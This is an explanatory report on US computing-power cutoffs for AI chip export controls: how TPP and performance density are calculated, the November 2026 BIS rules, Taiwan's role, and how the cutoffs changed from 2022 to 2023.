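# Computing-power cutoffs in AI chip export controls: how the United States sets them and how allies are brought to match them

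## What is an export control on AI chips?

An export control is a legal requirement to get a government's permission, called a licence, before sending certain goods, software or technical knowledge abroad. Governments apply export controls to weapons and to dual-use goods, which are civilian products that also have military uses. Since October 2022 the United States has applied them to AI chips, the processors that do the huge numbers of parallel calculations needed to train and run AI models. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client note from the law firm Morrison Foerster, the aim is to limit how much computing power companies headquartered in China can obtain to develop and deploy frontier AI models.

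The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, writes these controls into the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) and enforces them. BIS mostly sets cutoffs for computing power rather than listing particular chip models, and an exporter needs a licence to send a chip above a cutoff to certain countries. American companies design most of the chips above the cutoffs, and Taiwanese companies make them. BIS is therefore trying to regulate goods that are made and shipped under another government's law, so the US government cares whether that government has its own controls and whether its cutoffs match.

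### One server, from design to data centre

Suppose a data-centre operator in Malaysia buys a server built around Nvidia processors. Nvidia designs the processors in California and sends the design files to TSMC, a Taiwanese company that is the world's largest foundry, a manufacturer of chips that other companies design. Sending the files is already an export, because the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) cover technology as well as goods, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) could require a licence for it. But Taiwan is a favoured destination, so an order like this normally goes ahead without a licence.

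The rest of the server's route can lie entirely outside the United States, but US law still applies to the chip because of the foreign direct product rule (FDPR), which extends US licensing to goods that foreign factories make with US technology, software or tools. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) describes items under its jurisdiction as "subject to the EAR", the Export Administration Regulations. Moving such an item from one foreign country to another is a re-export. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Transfer (in-country)* defines a transfer as a change of user or use within the same foreign country. BIS can require a licence for an export, a re-export or a transfer, so it can require one for every handover on the server's route.

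Chips leaving the foundry come under a rule that BIS issued in January 2025, *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures*, which sets out checks for foundries and for the companies that package and test chips, known as OSATs. BIS presumes that an advanced logic chip is an AI chip for data centres, and so falls under entry 3A090 of the US control list, unless the manufacturer can show otherwise. When BIS (2026) amended the rule in April, it described three ways to do so, which rely on a designer approved by BIS, an OSAT approved by BIS, or a designer that meets set criteria and so counts as "authorized".

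BIS narrowed these routes in a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. A chip whose designer is neither approved nor authorized now needs a licence for every destination, and most foreign designers outside a group of US partners and Taiwan cannot become authorized. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), another law firm's summary, identifies Israeli designers as immediately affected. According to *TSMC setzt Aufträge für China-Chips aus* (2026), a report in the Austrian magazine trend, TSMC suspended Chinese designers' orders within days, and these designers will generally have to use older manufacturing processes of 28 or 40 nanometres. Most leading AI chips use processes of seven nanometres or less.

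Next, a packager joins the processor to stacks of fast memory on a common base. TSMC does much of this itself, on orders from Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom, according to *新規出爐 美算力管制 瞄準東南亞*, a Taiwanese news report from 聯合新聞網. Other chips go to an outsourced assembly and test company (OSAT). If the OSAT is also in Taiwan, the handover is a transfer within the country, and the foundry rule applies to it too. The memory is controlled separately, under entry 3A090.c.

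A server assembler such as Foxconn then mounts the packaged chips on boards and builds the boards into a server. This changes the product's category, because entry 4A090 covers computers that contain AI chips, and a set of entries ending in ".z" covers other products that contain them. If Foxconn ships the boards to another country for final assembly, the shipment is a re-export, which may need a licence unless an exception applies. In November, BIS kept an exception for this kind of work, called Advanced Compute Manufacturing.

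When the finished server is flown from Taiwan to Malaysia, the shipment counts as another re-export under US law. Since 19 November, BIS has required a licence for it unless the buyer or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States, in which case the shipper must report the transaction. Under Taiwanese law the shipment is an export, but Taiwan has not yet put AI servers or the most advanced chips on its list of strategic high-tech commodities (SHTC), which need a permit. Taiwan's customs officers therefore have no matching rule to enforce for now, and the United States has no officers of its own at the airport.

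After delivery, a change of user or use may also need a licence, for example if the Malaysian operator sells the server to a neighbour or starts renting its computing power to a Chinese company.

A company other than the one holding the goods often applies for the export licence. Taiwan's Ministry of Economic Affairs said on 17 November that Taiwanese chip and server makers work mainly to customers' orders, and that the US customer placing the order applies to BIS for the licence (聯合新聞網, *美國BIS對超級智慧晶片、伺服器遠端存取出口管制升級 經濟部說話了*, 2026). The statement uses the November rule's new name for the goods, super intelligence (SI) chips. Having the customer apply suits a manufacturer with a few large American clients, but gives it little direct part in licensing the goods it ships.

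### Goods, buyers and uses

A government can attach a licence requirement to the item, to the buyer or to the use.

An item-based control applies to a list of goods with technical descriptions. Entries 3A090 and 4A090 are of this type, and so is the EU's list, which among other things covers any integrated circuit with a total processing performance (TPP, a measure of peak computing power) of at least 6,000, according to The National Law Review. The exporter works out the chip's TPP, compares it with the entry and, if the chip is covered, checks whether the destination requires a licence. A sale may need a licence even if the buyer has a good reputation. Computing-power cutoffs belong to this type of control, which has the advantage that two companies with the same chip should reach the same answer.

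Buyer-based controls work from a blacklist. The United States uses the Entity List, to which BIS has added chip designers as well as purchasers of finished chips. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More products and countries added to export restrictions on advanced chips* describes how BIS listed two Chinese developers of advanced computing chips and their subsidiaries, 13 entities in all. Foundries now need a licence to send chips to any of them or to anyone acting on their behalf, even if the listed companies designed the chips themselves. Taiwan also keeps a blacklist, which has more than 11,660 organisations and individuals on it, according to *管得住技術 才守得住矽盾*, a November 2026 editorial in the newspaper 經濟日報. Because a blacklist stops only the buyers named on it, a buyer who expects to be refused can try ordering through an unlisted company.

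A use-based control depends on what the chips will be used for, and it can apply even when neither the chip nor the buyer raises concern. Under the November 2026 rule, for example, Japan as a destination does not trigger a licence requirement for AI servers. But BIS requires a licence if the exporter knows that the servers will go into a data centre that provides more than 12 million of aggregate TPP (the TPP of many chips added together) to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China. BIS also requires a licence if the data centre's owner takes on such customers later, even if the owner had no part in the original sale. Data centres that were already serving Chinese customers on this scale have 90 days from the rule's effective date to get a licence if they want to continue.

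BIS wrote this control because renting a chip over the internet can be nearly as good as owning it, and a control on shipments alone does not cover rentals. Its weak point is that it depends on the exporter's "knowledge". Before the hardware leaves, the exporter has to find out who will use a data centre and how heavily, and for many sales that is harder than determining what the chip can do. The three types of control overlap in practice, so a sale may be allowed under the item list for its destination and still be restricted because of the buyer or the use.

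### Country groups and standards of review

Whether an item above a cutoff needs a licence depends on where it is going, so BIS sorts countries into groups. Groups that begin with A contain close partners, while those that begin with D contain countries that BIS treats as a risk: D:1 for national security, D:4 for missile technology, and D:5 for countries under a US arms embargo. China, which here includes Hong Kong, is in D:5. AI chip rules usually name D:5 together with Macau. According to law firms' accounts, the November rule treats shipments of advanced AI chips roughly as follows.

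| Destination | Licence needed because of the destination? | Main relief |
|---|---|---|
| China, Macau and the rest of D:5 | Yes | A milder review standard for some chips going to China and Macau |
| Countries in D:1 and D:4 | Yes | Varies by country |
| Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil | Yes, since 19 November 2026 | None needed for qualifying buyers with a US headquarters or parent |
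| United Arab Emirates | Yes | None needed if every party has prior approval |
| Taiwan and close US partners | No | Not applicable, though the buyer or the use can still trigger a licence |

BIS listed the five countries in the third row because it saw a risk of diversion there, in which controlled goods reach a buyer or country for which no one holds a licence. Three of them, Singapore, Malaysia and Brazil, are ordinary trading partners with large data-centre industries, so exports to a country on good terms with Washington can evidently still need licences.

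The EU sorts destinations differently. National authorities in the member states grant the licences, and a standing authorisation named EU001 lets exporters send most listed goods to nine countries without applying each time: Australia, Canada, Iceland, Japan, New Zealand, Norway, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and the United States. EU001 doesn't cover Taiwan, so exporters in Germany and Texas can need different paperwork to send the same chip to Taipei, even if they agree on its TPP.

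A licence requirement is also less strict than a ban, and its effect depends on the standard officials use to judge applications. Under a presumption of denial, they refuse unless the applicant can give a strong reason to do otherwise, so most companies do not apply. Under case-by-case review, they weigh each application on its merits. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) moved certain chips for China and Macau from presumption of denial to case-by-case review, subject to conditions, in its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). The change covered Nvidia's H200 and its equivalents, along with less advanced chips. The H200 still needed a licence for China, but a sale that had been very unlikely became possible. BIS also reviews applications case by case for the five countries added in November, according to The Thaiger's *Thailand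 among five countries facing new US AI chip restrictions*.

### Why Taiwan's law matters

Taiwan makes more than 90 per cent of the world's most advanced chips for training and running AI systems, according to The Standard's *Taiwan says exports hit record in September on AI demand* (2026). Buyers therefore have few alternatives to its foundries.

Taiwan's share of AI server assembly is harder to measure. Foxconn makes about 40 per cent of the world's AI servers, and its chairman expects 45 per cent in 2027 and aims for half the market after that (*Тайваньский гигант планирует производить каждый второй ИИ-сервер в мире*, 2026, a Russian-language news report). But that is a company's share, and Foxconn is expanding its plants in North America and Europe as well as Asia. A server it builds in Texas does not appear in Taiwan's customs records and falls outside Taiwan's export law. Trade statistics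 are a better measure of what passes through Taiwan. Data-processing machines made up 33.5 per cent of Taiwan's $574.3 billion of exports between January and August 2026, or about $192 billion (Chatterjee, 2026, *Is Taiwan's AI engine on fire?*). The category includes ordinary computers, so the figure for AI servers must be lower.

Taiwan's exports to ASEAN, the Southeast Asian bloc that includes four of the five newly restricted countries, reached a record $18.9 billion in September 2026, up 93.4 per cent from a year earlier. BIS sees a problem with this route, although most of the trade is no doubt legitimate and much of it is not in servers. Taiwan's customs service is the authority that sees these goods leave.

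Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan to keep high-value server work despite overseas shifts* (2026) cites an industry analyst who expects more server capacity to move overseas while production of GPU boards, the circuit boards that carry the AI processors, stays in Taiwan. If that is right, Taiwan's export law will reach fewer finished servers over time but will still cover the most important parts.

Taiwan's export restrictions for China currently cover 12 kinds of chipmaking equipment but no integrated circuits, and carry no matching criminal penalty, according to 許 (2026), *立院公聽會討論修貿易法 防堵高階晶片輸出中國*, a report on a legislative hearing of 2 November. Prosecutors have to charge AI chip smugglers with some other offence, as The Straits Times' *Taiwan to curb AI chip exports to China as part of US trade deal* explains.

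### The position at the end of 2026

The United States and the EU both have computing-power cutoffs in force. The latest American rule dates from 19 November and the latest EU list from 20 November. Taiwan has announced that it will follow. Its economics minister, Kung Ming-hsin, said in an interview on 12 October that the government would add AI servers and cutting-edge chips to its control list, which would make shipping restricted AI hardware to China a crime. He would not say when. He tied the plan to the Agreement on Reciprocal Trade (ART), which Taiwan and the United States signed in February 2026. TechNews' *台灣強化高科技貨品出口管制，經濟部積極回應並更新實體清單* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that officials were already considering a computing-power cutoff in June. In early November the ministry was still studying the details. On 4 December a senior official confirmed to Taiwan's legislature that the agreement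 had not yet been sent there, according to 聯合新聞網's *半導體赴美投資享2.5倍豁免 經部力爭晶片鏈豁免美關稅*.

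## How is a chip's regulated computing power calculated?

The US cutoffs apply to two numbers, total processing performance (TPP) and performance density. TPP measures how much arithmetic a chip can do at its peak, and performance density is TPP divided by an area of silicon. Both are defined in the notes to entry 3A090 of the US control list, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) printed in full in February 2025 and has since amended in parts. To calculate the two numbers, an exporter needs the manufacturer's datasheet for the chip and the size of the chip's dies, the pieces of silicon that carry the circuits.

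### Total processing performance

Most of the work in training or running a neural network consists of one small operation repeated an enormous number of times: the chip multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a running total. Engineers call this a multiply-accumulate, and BIS writes it as D = A × B + C. The formula counts these operations:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

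MacTOPS is the number of multiply-accumulates that the chip could theoretically do in a second, in trillions.

The formula has a factor of 2 because chip datasheets count a multiply-accumulate as two operations, one multiplication and one addition, and BIS follows that convention. The datasheet figure (in TOPS for whole numbers, or teraFLOPS for numbers with a decimal point) therefore usually equals 2 × MacTOPS, and the exporter only has to multiply it by the bit length.

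The bit length is the number of binary digits the chip uses to represent each number. Halving it makes the numbers less precise but typically lets the chip process twice as many in the same time. Multiplying the chip's processing rate by the bit length therefore makes rates at different bit lengths comparable. In BIS's example, a chip reaches a TPP of 4,800 with 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits or 300 trillion at 16 bits.

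The bit length is that of the inputs to the multiplication, or of the longer input if they differ. When a chip multiplies a 4-bit number by an 8-bit number, the bit length is 8. Chips often keep the running total, C, at 32 bits to limit rounding errors, but that has no effect on TPP. Many chips can work at several bit lengths with a different TPP at each, and BIS uses the highest.

The last step is to add up the TPP of every processing unit on the chip, so dividing the same computing power among several kinds of unit does not lower the total. The calculation applies whatever the product is called. BIS's examples include graphics processors (GPUs), tensor processors (TPUs), vision processors, programmable logic chips and custom chips ordered for a single purpose.

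The calculation uses a chip's theoretical peak, which chips rarely approach in real work. BIS assumes that the peak is the highest rate the manufacturer claims in its manual or brochure. An exporter can therefore classify a chip without testing it, but the result depends on the manufacturer's claims about its own product.

For some sales to China, the Bureau of Industry and Security now requires an independent laboratory in the United States to confirm a chip's specifications before export. The requirement comes from the January 2026 rule that moved the Nvidia H200 and comparable chips to case-by-case review. The laboratory can test a sample from each batch. The applicant must also explain any change in the chip model's specifications since its launch.

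### The H100 worked through

Trained networks often contain many zeros, and multiplying by zero is wasted work. Nvidia's recent data-centre chips can skip half the multiplications when the zeros fall in a suitable pattern. This feature, called sparsity, doubles the rate advertised on the datasheet, but BIS does not count the gain. If a chip can process both sparse and dense matrices (tables of numbers with and without many zeros), its TPP is the value for dense matrices.

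Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip released in 2022, shows how the steps fit together:

1. The datasheet lists 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations per second with sparsity.
2. Without sparsity the rate is half that, or 1,979 trillion.
3. This figure already counts each multiply-accumulate as two operations, so it equals 2 × MacTOPS.
4. Multiplying by 8 bits gives a TPP of 15,832, or about 15,800.

Using 16-bit operations gives the same TPP for the H100. The chip can do 989.5 trillion of them per second on dense matrices, and 989.5 × 16 is also 15,832. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites a similar TechCrunch estimate, that about 750 H100 or H200 chips have a combined TPP of 12 million, or about 16,000 each.

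An exporter who uses performance figures that assume sparsity, or who doubles a datasheet figure that is already doubled, would calculate the H100's TPP as 31,664. This would not change the H100's classification, because the correct and incorrect results are both far above the cutoffs in 3A090. But the H200 has the same peak computing power, and BIS reviews sales of chips to China case by case only if their TPP is below 21,000. The error would therefore make the H200 appear ineligible for that review.

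### Performance density

Performance density is TPP divided by the "applicable die area" in square millimetres. BIS counts the full area of every logic die (a die that processes data) made with a non-planar process, in which the transistors stand up from the surface of the silicon instead of lying flat in it. Foundries generally use such processes for chips of 16 nanometres and below, so every leading AI chip is made with one.

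The area used to calculate a chip's density includes the parts that do no multiplying, such as on-chip memory and the circuits that move data in and out. It also includes any processing units that the manufacturer has switched off. Counting these parts lowers the density. The separate stacks of memory beside the processor do not count because they are not logic dies.

For the H100, the die measures 814 square millimetres, and 15,832 divided by 814 is about 19.4.

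A logic die made on an older, planar process adds nothing to the applicable area. A chip with only such dies would have an applicable area of zero, so its performance density would be undefined. BIS could still control the chip on TPP alone, although it would be hard to reach a high TPP with an older process.

### The cutoffs in 3A090

Entry 3A090 has two paragraphs for processors, .a and .b, each with two tests. A chip that meets any one of the four tests is covered.

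| Paragraph | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a.1 | 4,800 or more | Any |
| 3A090.a.2 | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b.1 | 2,400 or more, but less than 4,800 | 1.6 or more, but less than 5.92 |
| 3A090.b.2 | 1,600 or more | 3.2 or more, but less than 5.92 |

Paragraph .a covers the most capable chips. Paragraph .b covers a band beneath them, which BIS restricts less tightly. A chip with a TPP below 1,600 falls outside both paragraphs, whatever its density.

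The density test makes it much less convenient, though not impossible, to avoid the controls by splitting a chip into smaller ones. If Nvidia cut the H100's design into four equal chips, each would have a TPP of 3,958. That is below the first test's threshold of 4,800, so under that test alone a customer could buy four small chips instead of one H100. But each small chip would have a quarter of the computing power on a quarter of the area, so its density would still be 19.4 and it would fall under 3A090.a.2. Nvidia would have to cut the design into ten to get each chip's TPP below 1,600, and the customer would then have to connect ten small chips.

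A designer can also spread the computing power over more silicon. To keep a chip with a TPP just under 4,800 out of paragraph .b, the applicable area would have to be more than 3,000 square millimetres, nearly four times the area of the H100's die. That much silicon is expensive for a chip with less than a third of the H100's computing power.

The tests overlap in one place because 3A090.b.2 has no upper limit on TPP. A chip with a TPP of 6,000 and a performance density of 4 meets the wording of both a.1 and b.2. The exporter would have to treat it as a 3A090.a chip, since meeting either test in 3A090.a is enough.

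### What changed on 19 November 2026

The November rule amended the part of the regulations that contains 3A090, but it appears not to have changed the cutoffs. The summary of the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) mentions no new TPP or density cutoff for chips, and neither Morrison Foerster nor Holland & Knight lists one among the rule's main changes.

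BIS did change other parts of the entry. The February 2025 version required a licence to send 3A090.a chips anywhere in the world, under the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS published in January 2025 but never enforced. BIS has now formally withdrawn that rule and requires a licence only for a narrower set of destinations. It also removed two licence exceptions for 3A090.a chips, Artificial Intelligence Authorization and Low Processing Performance.

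Note 1 to the entry, which contains the presumption for foundries, also changed. The Bureau of Industry and Security had already amended the note in April, moving a deadline from 13 April to 31 December 2026 to give chip designers more time to apply for approved status.

In the November rule, BIS replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" because an executive order told agencies to do so. The new term does not refer to a higher level of computing power, and the change does not affect the calculation. Neither term appears in the TPP formula or the cutoffs in 3A090.

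### Chips that are not for data centres

Graphics cards for video games do the same kind of arithmetic as AI chips, and the most powerful ones reach the cutoffs. In Note 2 to the entry, BIS excludes a chip from 3A090.a and 3A090.b, whatever its density, if the manufacturer has not designed or marketed it for data centres and its TPP is below 4,800. For example, a gaming chip with a TPP of 4,700 on a die of 600 square millimetres is outside the entry even though its density is 7.8.

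A gaming chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more falls under 3A090.a, but its exporter may be able to use a licence exception, a standing permission to ship without a licence under certain conditions. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2023) created one exception, Notified Advanced Computing (NAC), in its October 2023 rule. NAC covers China, Macau and the other arms-embargoed countries in group D:5, and requires the exporter to notify BIS before shipping. Another exception, Advanced Computing Authorized (ACA), covers other restricted destinations and doesn't require advance notice. Which chips qualify for each exception depends on their purpose.

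| Chip | Designed or marketed for data centres | Not designed or marketed for data centres |
|---|---|---|
| Meets 3A090.a, TPP of 4,800 or more | Covered; NAC and ACA not available | Covered; NAC and ACA possible |
| Meets 3A090.a on density, TPP below 4,800 | Covered; NAC and ACA not available | Outside the entry |
| Meets 3A090.b only, TPP below 4,800 | Covered; NAC and ACA possible | Outside the entry |

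Only this part of the calculation depends on the maker's intention as well as the hardware. Two chips with identical TPP and density can be in different rows of the control list because one company sells its chip to gamers and the other to cloud providers. The distinction spares BIS from having to license mass-market consumer goods. It is also easy to criticise, because a buyer can put gaming cards in a server without changing their classification. The TPP limit of 4,800 reduces this problem somewhat, since the fastest gaming cards exceed it.

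Foundries cannot rely on the data-centre note alone, because the Bureau of Industry and Security's presumption for foundries covers a chip's purpose as well as its computing power. A foundry often does not know a chip's TPP, which is partly why one way of overcoming the presumption uses an estimated transistor count instead.

### Six chips compared

The table applies the definitions to Nvidia and AMD products that come up often in the debate over the controls. The rates are the manufacturers' published peaks, without sparsity, in trillions of operations per second.

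| Chip | Peak rate and bit length | TPP | Applicable die area (mm²) | Performance density | US classification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 624 at 8 bits | 4,992 | 826 | 6.0 | 3A090.a |
| Nvidia H20 | 296 at 8 bits | 2,368 | 814 | 2.9 | Outside 3A090.a and .b |
| Nvidia RTX 4090 (gaming) | 660.6 at 8 bits | 5,285 | 609 | 8.7 | 3A090.a; NAC and ACA possible |
| Nvidia H100 and H200 | 1,979 at 8 bits | 15,832 | 814 | 19.4 | 3A090.a |
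| AMD MI325X | 2,614 at 8 bits | 20,912 | About 2,400 | About 9 | 3A090.a |
| Nvidia B300 | About 15,000 at 4 bits | About 60,000 | About 1,500 | About 40 | 3A090.a |

The die areas for the last two chips are third-party estimates, and the B300's peak rate varies somewhat between versions. Neither affects the classification, because both chips have a TPP far above 4,800, where density no longer matters.

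The H20 comes closest to being covered. Nvidia designed it for the Chinese market after BIS tightened the cutoffs in 2023, and its TPP is 32 below the 2,400 minimum in 3A090.b.1. Its die is the size of the H100's, with most of the computing power disabled. Because the disabled parts still count as die area, the density is only 2.9, also below the 3.2 minimum in 3A090.b.2. If Nvidia had fitted the same computing power on a die of 740 square millimetres or less, paragraph .b would have covered the chip.

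The performance density of AMD's MI325X depends heavily on which dies count toward its area. The chip has eight computing dies, with a total area of about 920 square millimetres, stacked on four larger dies that mostly handle memory and communication. The larger dies' area also counts because they are made with a non-planar process. If BIS counted only the computing dies, the density would be about 23 instead of 9.

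The rule on bit length matters most for the B300, which Nvidia designed to be especially fast with 4-bit numbers. Companies increasingly use these to run finished models. The B300's TPP is about 40,000 at 8 bits and about 60,000 at 4 bits, so the higher figure is its regulated value. That figure applies even if a customer plans to use the chip only for 8-bit work.

### Servers and other products

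Companies that buy AI computing power usually buy servers rather than loose chips. The United States classifies a server by the chips inside it. If any of them meets the tests in 3A090.a or 3A090.b, entry 4A090 covers the server. The exporter does not need to calculate a TPP for the whole server.

A server with a single H100 is in 4A090, but a server with eight H20s is not, because none of its chips meets the tests, even though their combined TPP of 18,944 is more than the H100's. BIS uses aggregate TPP for other purposes, such as the 12 million cutoff for data centres.

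Many products with AI chips also fall under control-list entries other than 3A090 and 4A090. A server that can encrypt data, for example, may fall under 5A002 or 5A992, which cover encryption. Until October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) handled this overlap with a general reference to any other item on the list that met the limits in 3A090 or 4A090, so exporters had to compare a product with those two entries even after finding the right one for it. BIS then replaced the general reference with specific paragraphs ending in ".z" in nine entries. An AI server with encryption can now fall under 5A992.z, while an ordinary server with the same encryption stays in 5A992.

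BIS made these changes after companies complained about the first version of the controls. One commenter argued that only a small group of specialists could understand the rule, and another estimated that it affected tens of millions of components, products, programs and pieces of technical information. BIS rejected the first complaint but still shortened 3A090 and simplified the calculation.

If Note 2, the data-centre note, takes a chip out of 3A090, a laptop or desktop computer containing it does not fall under 4A090 or a .z paragraph because of that chip. A computer with an RTX 4090 does, since that chip's TPP is above 4,800. According to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the November rule for data centres covers associated software and technology as well as the chips, computers and .z products.

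### What TPP leaves out

TPP is a good guide to the most arithmetic a chip could do, but two chips with the same TPP can differ a great deal in practice. How much useful work a chip does also depends on how quickly data reaches its processing units, how well it works with other chips and how good its software is.

TPP leaves out memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip can read from its memory. For running finished models, this is the most important omission. A model with 70 billion parameters (the numbers that a network learns in training), each stored in 8 bits, takes up 70 gigabytes. To write one token, a word or part of a word, for a single user, the chip has to read more or less the whole model from memory. The H100 can read 3,350 gigabytes per second, so it can write at most about 48 tokens per second. The H20 can read about 4,000 gigabytes per second, which raises the limit to about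 57 tokens. The H20 could outperform the H100 on this task even though it has 15 per cent of the H100's TPP.

The example makes the H20 look better than it usually would in practice. Companies that run models usually serve many users at once, so each reading of the model produces tokens for all of them and the chip spends more of its time on arithmetic. Training also tends to depend more on computing power, so TPP is a better measure of a chip's value for training than for running models. Still, the gap was large enough for the US government to act on it. In April 2025 Nvidia disclosed that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China, although the chip was below the cutoffs. It said the same applied to any chip matching the H20's memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two.

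BIS controls fast memory in 3A090.c, which covers high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory chips that sit beside AI processors, when its bandwidth is more than 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre. The paragraph does not apply to memory in the same package as a processor if processing is the package's main function. A Chinese company buying the memory on its own therefore faces this control, but once a packager has joined the memory to a processor, the product's classification depends on the processor's TPP and density, not the memory's speed.

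Interconnect bandwidth, the speed at which chips exchange data, matters because the largest models do not fit on one chip. Developers train them on thousands of chips that must constantly share results, and when the links are slow, the processors sit idle. The H20's links to other chips run at 900 gigabytes per second, the same as the H100's. BIS included interconnect bandwidth in the first version of 3A090 but removed it in 2023.

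The effect of software is even harder to quantify. AMD's MI325X has about a third more TPP than Nvidia's H200, but developers whose programs rely on Nvidia's software tools may have to rewrite and tune those programs before the AMD chip runs near its peak. This performance gap can shrink as the software improves, while the chip's TPP stays the same.

In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began using memory bandwidth again, but only to help decide which chips qualify for case-by-case review for export to China or Macau. To qualify, a chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200, at 4,800 gigabytes per second, and the MI325X, at about 6,000, meet both conditions. The B300 meets neither. Applicants must also report the chip's interconnect bandwidth, memory capacity and power consumption at peak TPP, but BIS set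 no cutoffs for these.

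## Why have the US cutoffs moved since 2022?

The United States controlled computer exports by performance long before it regulated AI chips, and it had to keep raising the cutoffs. In the 1990s the measure was Composite Theoretical Performance, in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). National-security controls began at 260 MTOPS until 1998, when the government raised the cutoff to 2,000. A year later the Bureau of Export Administration, BIS's predecessor, raised another cutoff, for civilian buyers in a group of countries including China and Russia, from 7,000 to 12,300 MTOPS, according to its *Revision of High Performance Computer Licensing Policy*. Computers were improving so fast that owners of ordinary PCs were asking about export rules.

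In 2006 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) replaced the measure of computing power as well as the cutoff. Its *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) explains that the old formula could not properly distinguish clusters of cheap processors from the specialised vector supercomputers that mattered most for defence. The formula also counted arithmetic on short numbers, which any home computer could do by then, so it overstated a machine's scientific ability by up to a factor of two. The new measure, Adjusted Peak Performance (APP), counts only 64-bit arithmetic. An exporter multiplies each processor's peak rate by 0.9 if it is a vector processor and by 0.3 if it is not, then adds up the results in weighted teraflops (WT). BIS set the cutoff at 0.75 WT, partly because Chinese institutions had already built powerful clusters from off-the-shelf parts.

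The new cutoff also became outdated. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) raised it after the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, which agrees a common list of dual-use goods, decided to do so in December 2009. BIS's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2015 Plenary* records another increase. By 2022 the cutoff was 29 WT, and commercial servers with 32 processor sockets were about to pass it. The members raised it to 70 WT to allow for a few years' growth, according to BIS's *Implementation of 2021 Wassenaar Arrangement Decisions* (2023), and BIS expected no change in the number of licence applications. The cutoff had risen 93-fold in 17 years, doubling about every two and a half years.

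The president had to send Congress a report 60 days before each increase that affected the riskier countries. The Congressional Research Service's *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* mentions critics who thought several of these reports said too little about national security.

The main cutoff for AI chips, by contrast, has stayed at 4,800 since October 2022, although the fastest chips have become several times more powerful. BIS has instead changed the tests that go with it, added lower cutoffs beneath it and altered the standard for judging licence applications. The cutoff also counts calculations on short numbers, which make up most of an AI chip's work and which APP leaves out. APP adds up the processors in a computer, whereas BIS applies entry 3A090 to one chip at a time, as it told a commenter who found the two cutoffs inconsistent.

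### October 2022: computing power and link speed

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published the first AI chip cutoffs in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). It was worried that China would use advanced computers to design weapons, plan military operations and analyse intercepted signals. A chip fell under 3A090 if its computing power was at least 4,800, calculated in roughly the same way as today's TPP, and it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Category 3A991.p, which carried lighter restrictions, started much lower, at 8 trillion operations per second, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022).

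The link-speed condition made technical sense because slow links make a chip less useful for training large models. Nvidia's A100, the standard training chip when BIS was drafting the rule, had a computing power of 4,992 and links of exactly 600 gigabytes per second. BIS evidently set both cutoffs just low enough to include it.

But a chip had to meet both conditions to be controlled, so Nvidia only needed to bring its chips below one of them. In November 2022 it confirmed that it was offering Chinese customers the A800, an A100 with its links slowed to 400 gigabytes per second. In 2023 it added the H800, an H100 with its links slowed to the same speed. BIS also counted any higher speed that a chip could be programmed to reach, but Nvidia said that the A800 could not be programmed to exceed the limit.

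The H800 kept the H100's computing power of about 15,800, more than three times the cutoff. Its slower links to other chips were a handicap, but engineers could partly make up for them in software. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, reported in December 2024 that it had trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s.

### October 2023: density replaces link speed

After a year, the Bureau of Industry and Security concluded that some chips outside the cutoffs "could provide nearly comparable AI model training capability" to the controlled ones. It dropped the link-speed condition, so a computing power of 4,800 was enough to bring a chip under control. The A800 and H800 both exceeded that.

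BIS added the performance density test at the same time to stop customers from getting around the rule by buying larger numbers of smaller chips. Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules Modifying And Reinforcing The Restrictions* (2023) describes the result as the old performance cutoff plus a new one for density.

BIS also added the lower band in 3A090.b, reasoning that a buyer with enough money could still train large AI systems on such chips. It did not want to block every sale, so it created the NAC notification exception and gave itself 25 days to review each notice with other agencies. *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (Mondaq, 2023), a law-firm commentary, calls this a "gray zone" because BIS could restrict a chip after receiving a notice. BIS extended the licence requirement to more than 40 countries at the same time, after reports that Chinese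 companies were buying controlled chips through foreign subsidiaries.

Several changes came from the 43 public comments on the first rule. One commenter pointed out that BIS had based its cutoff on "operations" without defining the word, and that the industry had no agreed definition. BIS agreed and replaced the old calculation with TPP after consulting a technical advisory committee from industry. It had considered publishing a guide to the old calculation but decided a simpler one would be better.

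When a commenter asked how to calculate a chip's data transfer rate, BIS replied that it was keeping this parameter in the revised 3A090. But the cutoffs in the same document contain no transfer rate. The reply was probably left over from an earlier draft, and exporters had to follow the text of 3A090 itself.

Another commenter asked for more time before new rules took effect. BIS replied that a six-month delay in 2022 would have let Chinese buyers stockpile the parts they needed. It gave companies 30 days in 2023, but on 23 October, less than a week after BIS released the rule, the US government told Nvidia that the restrictions on its data-centre chips applied immediately.

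Nvidia then designed new products for China, including the H20, which fell just under the new cutoffs. The H20 could have links as fast as the H100's because the cutoffs no longer covered link speed.

| Chip | TPP | Link speed (GB/s) | October 2022 cutoffs | October 2023 cutoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Controlled | Controlled |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | Not controlled | Controlled |
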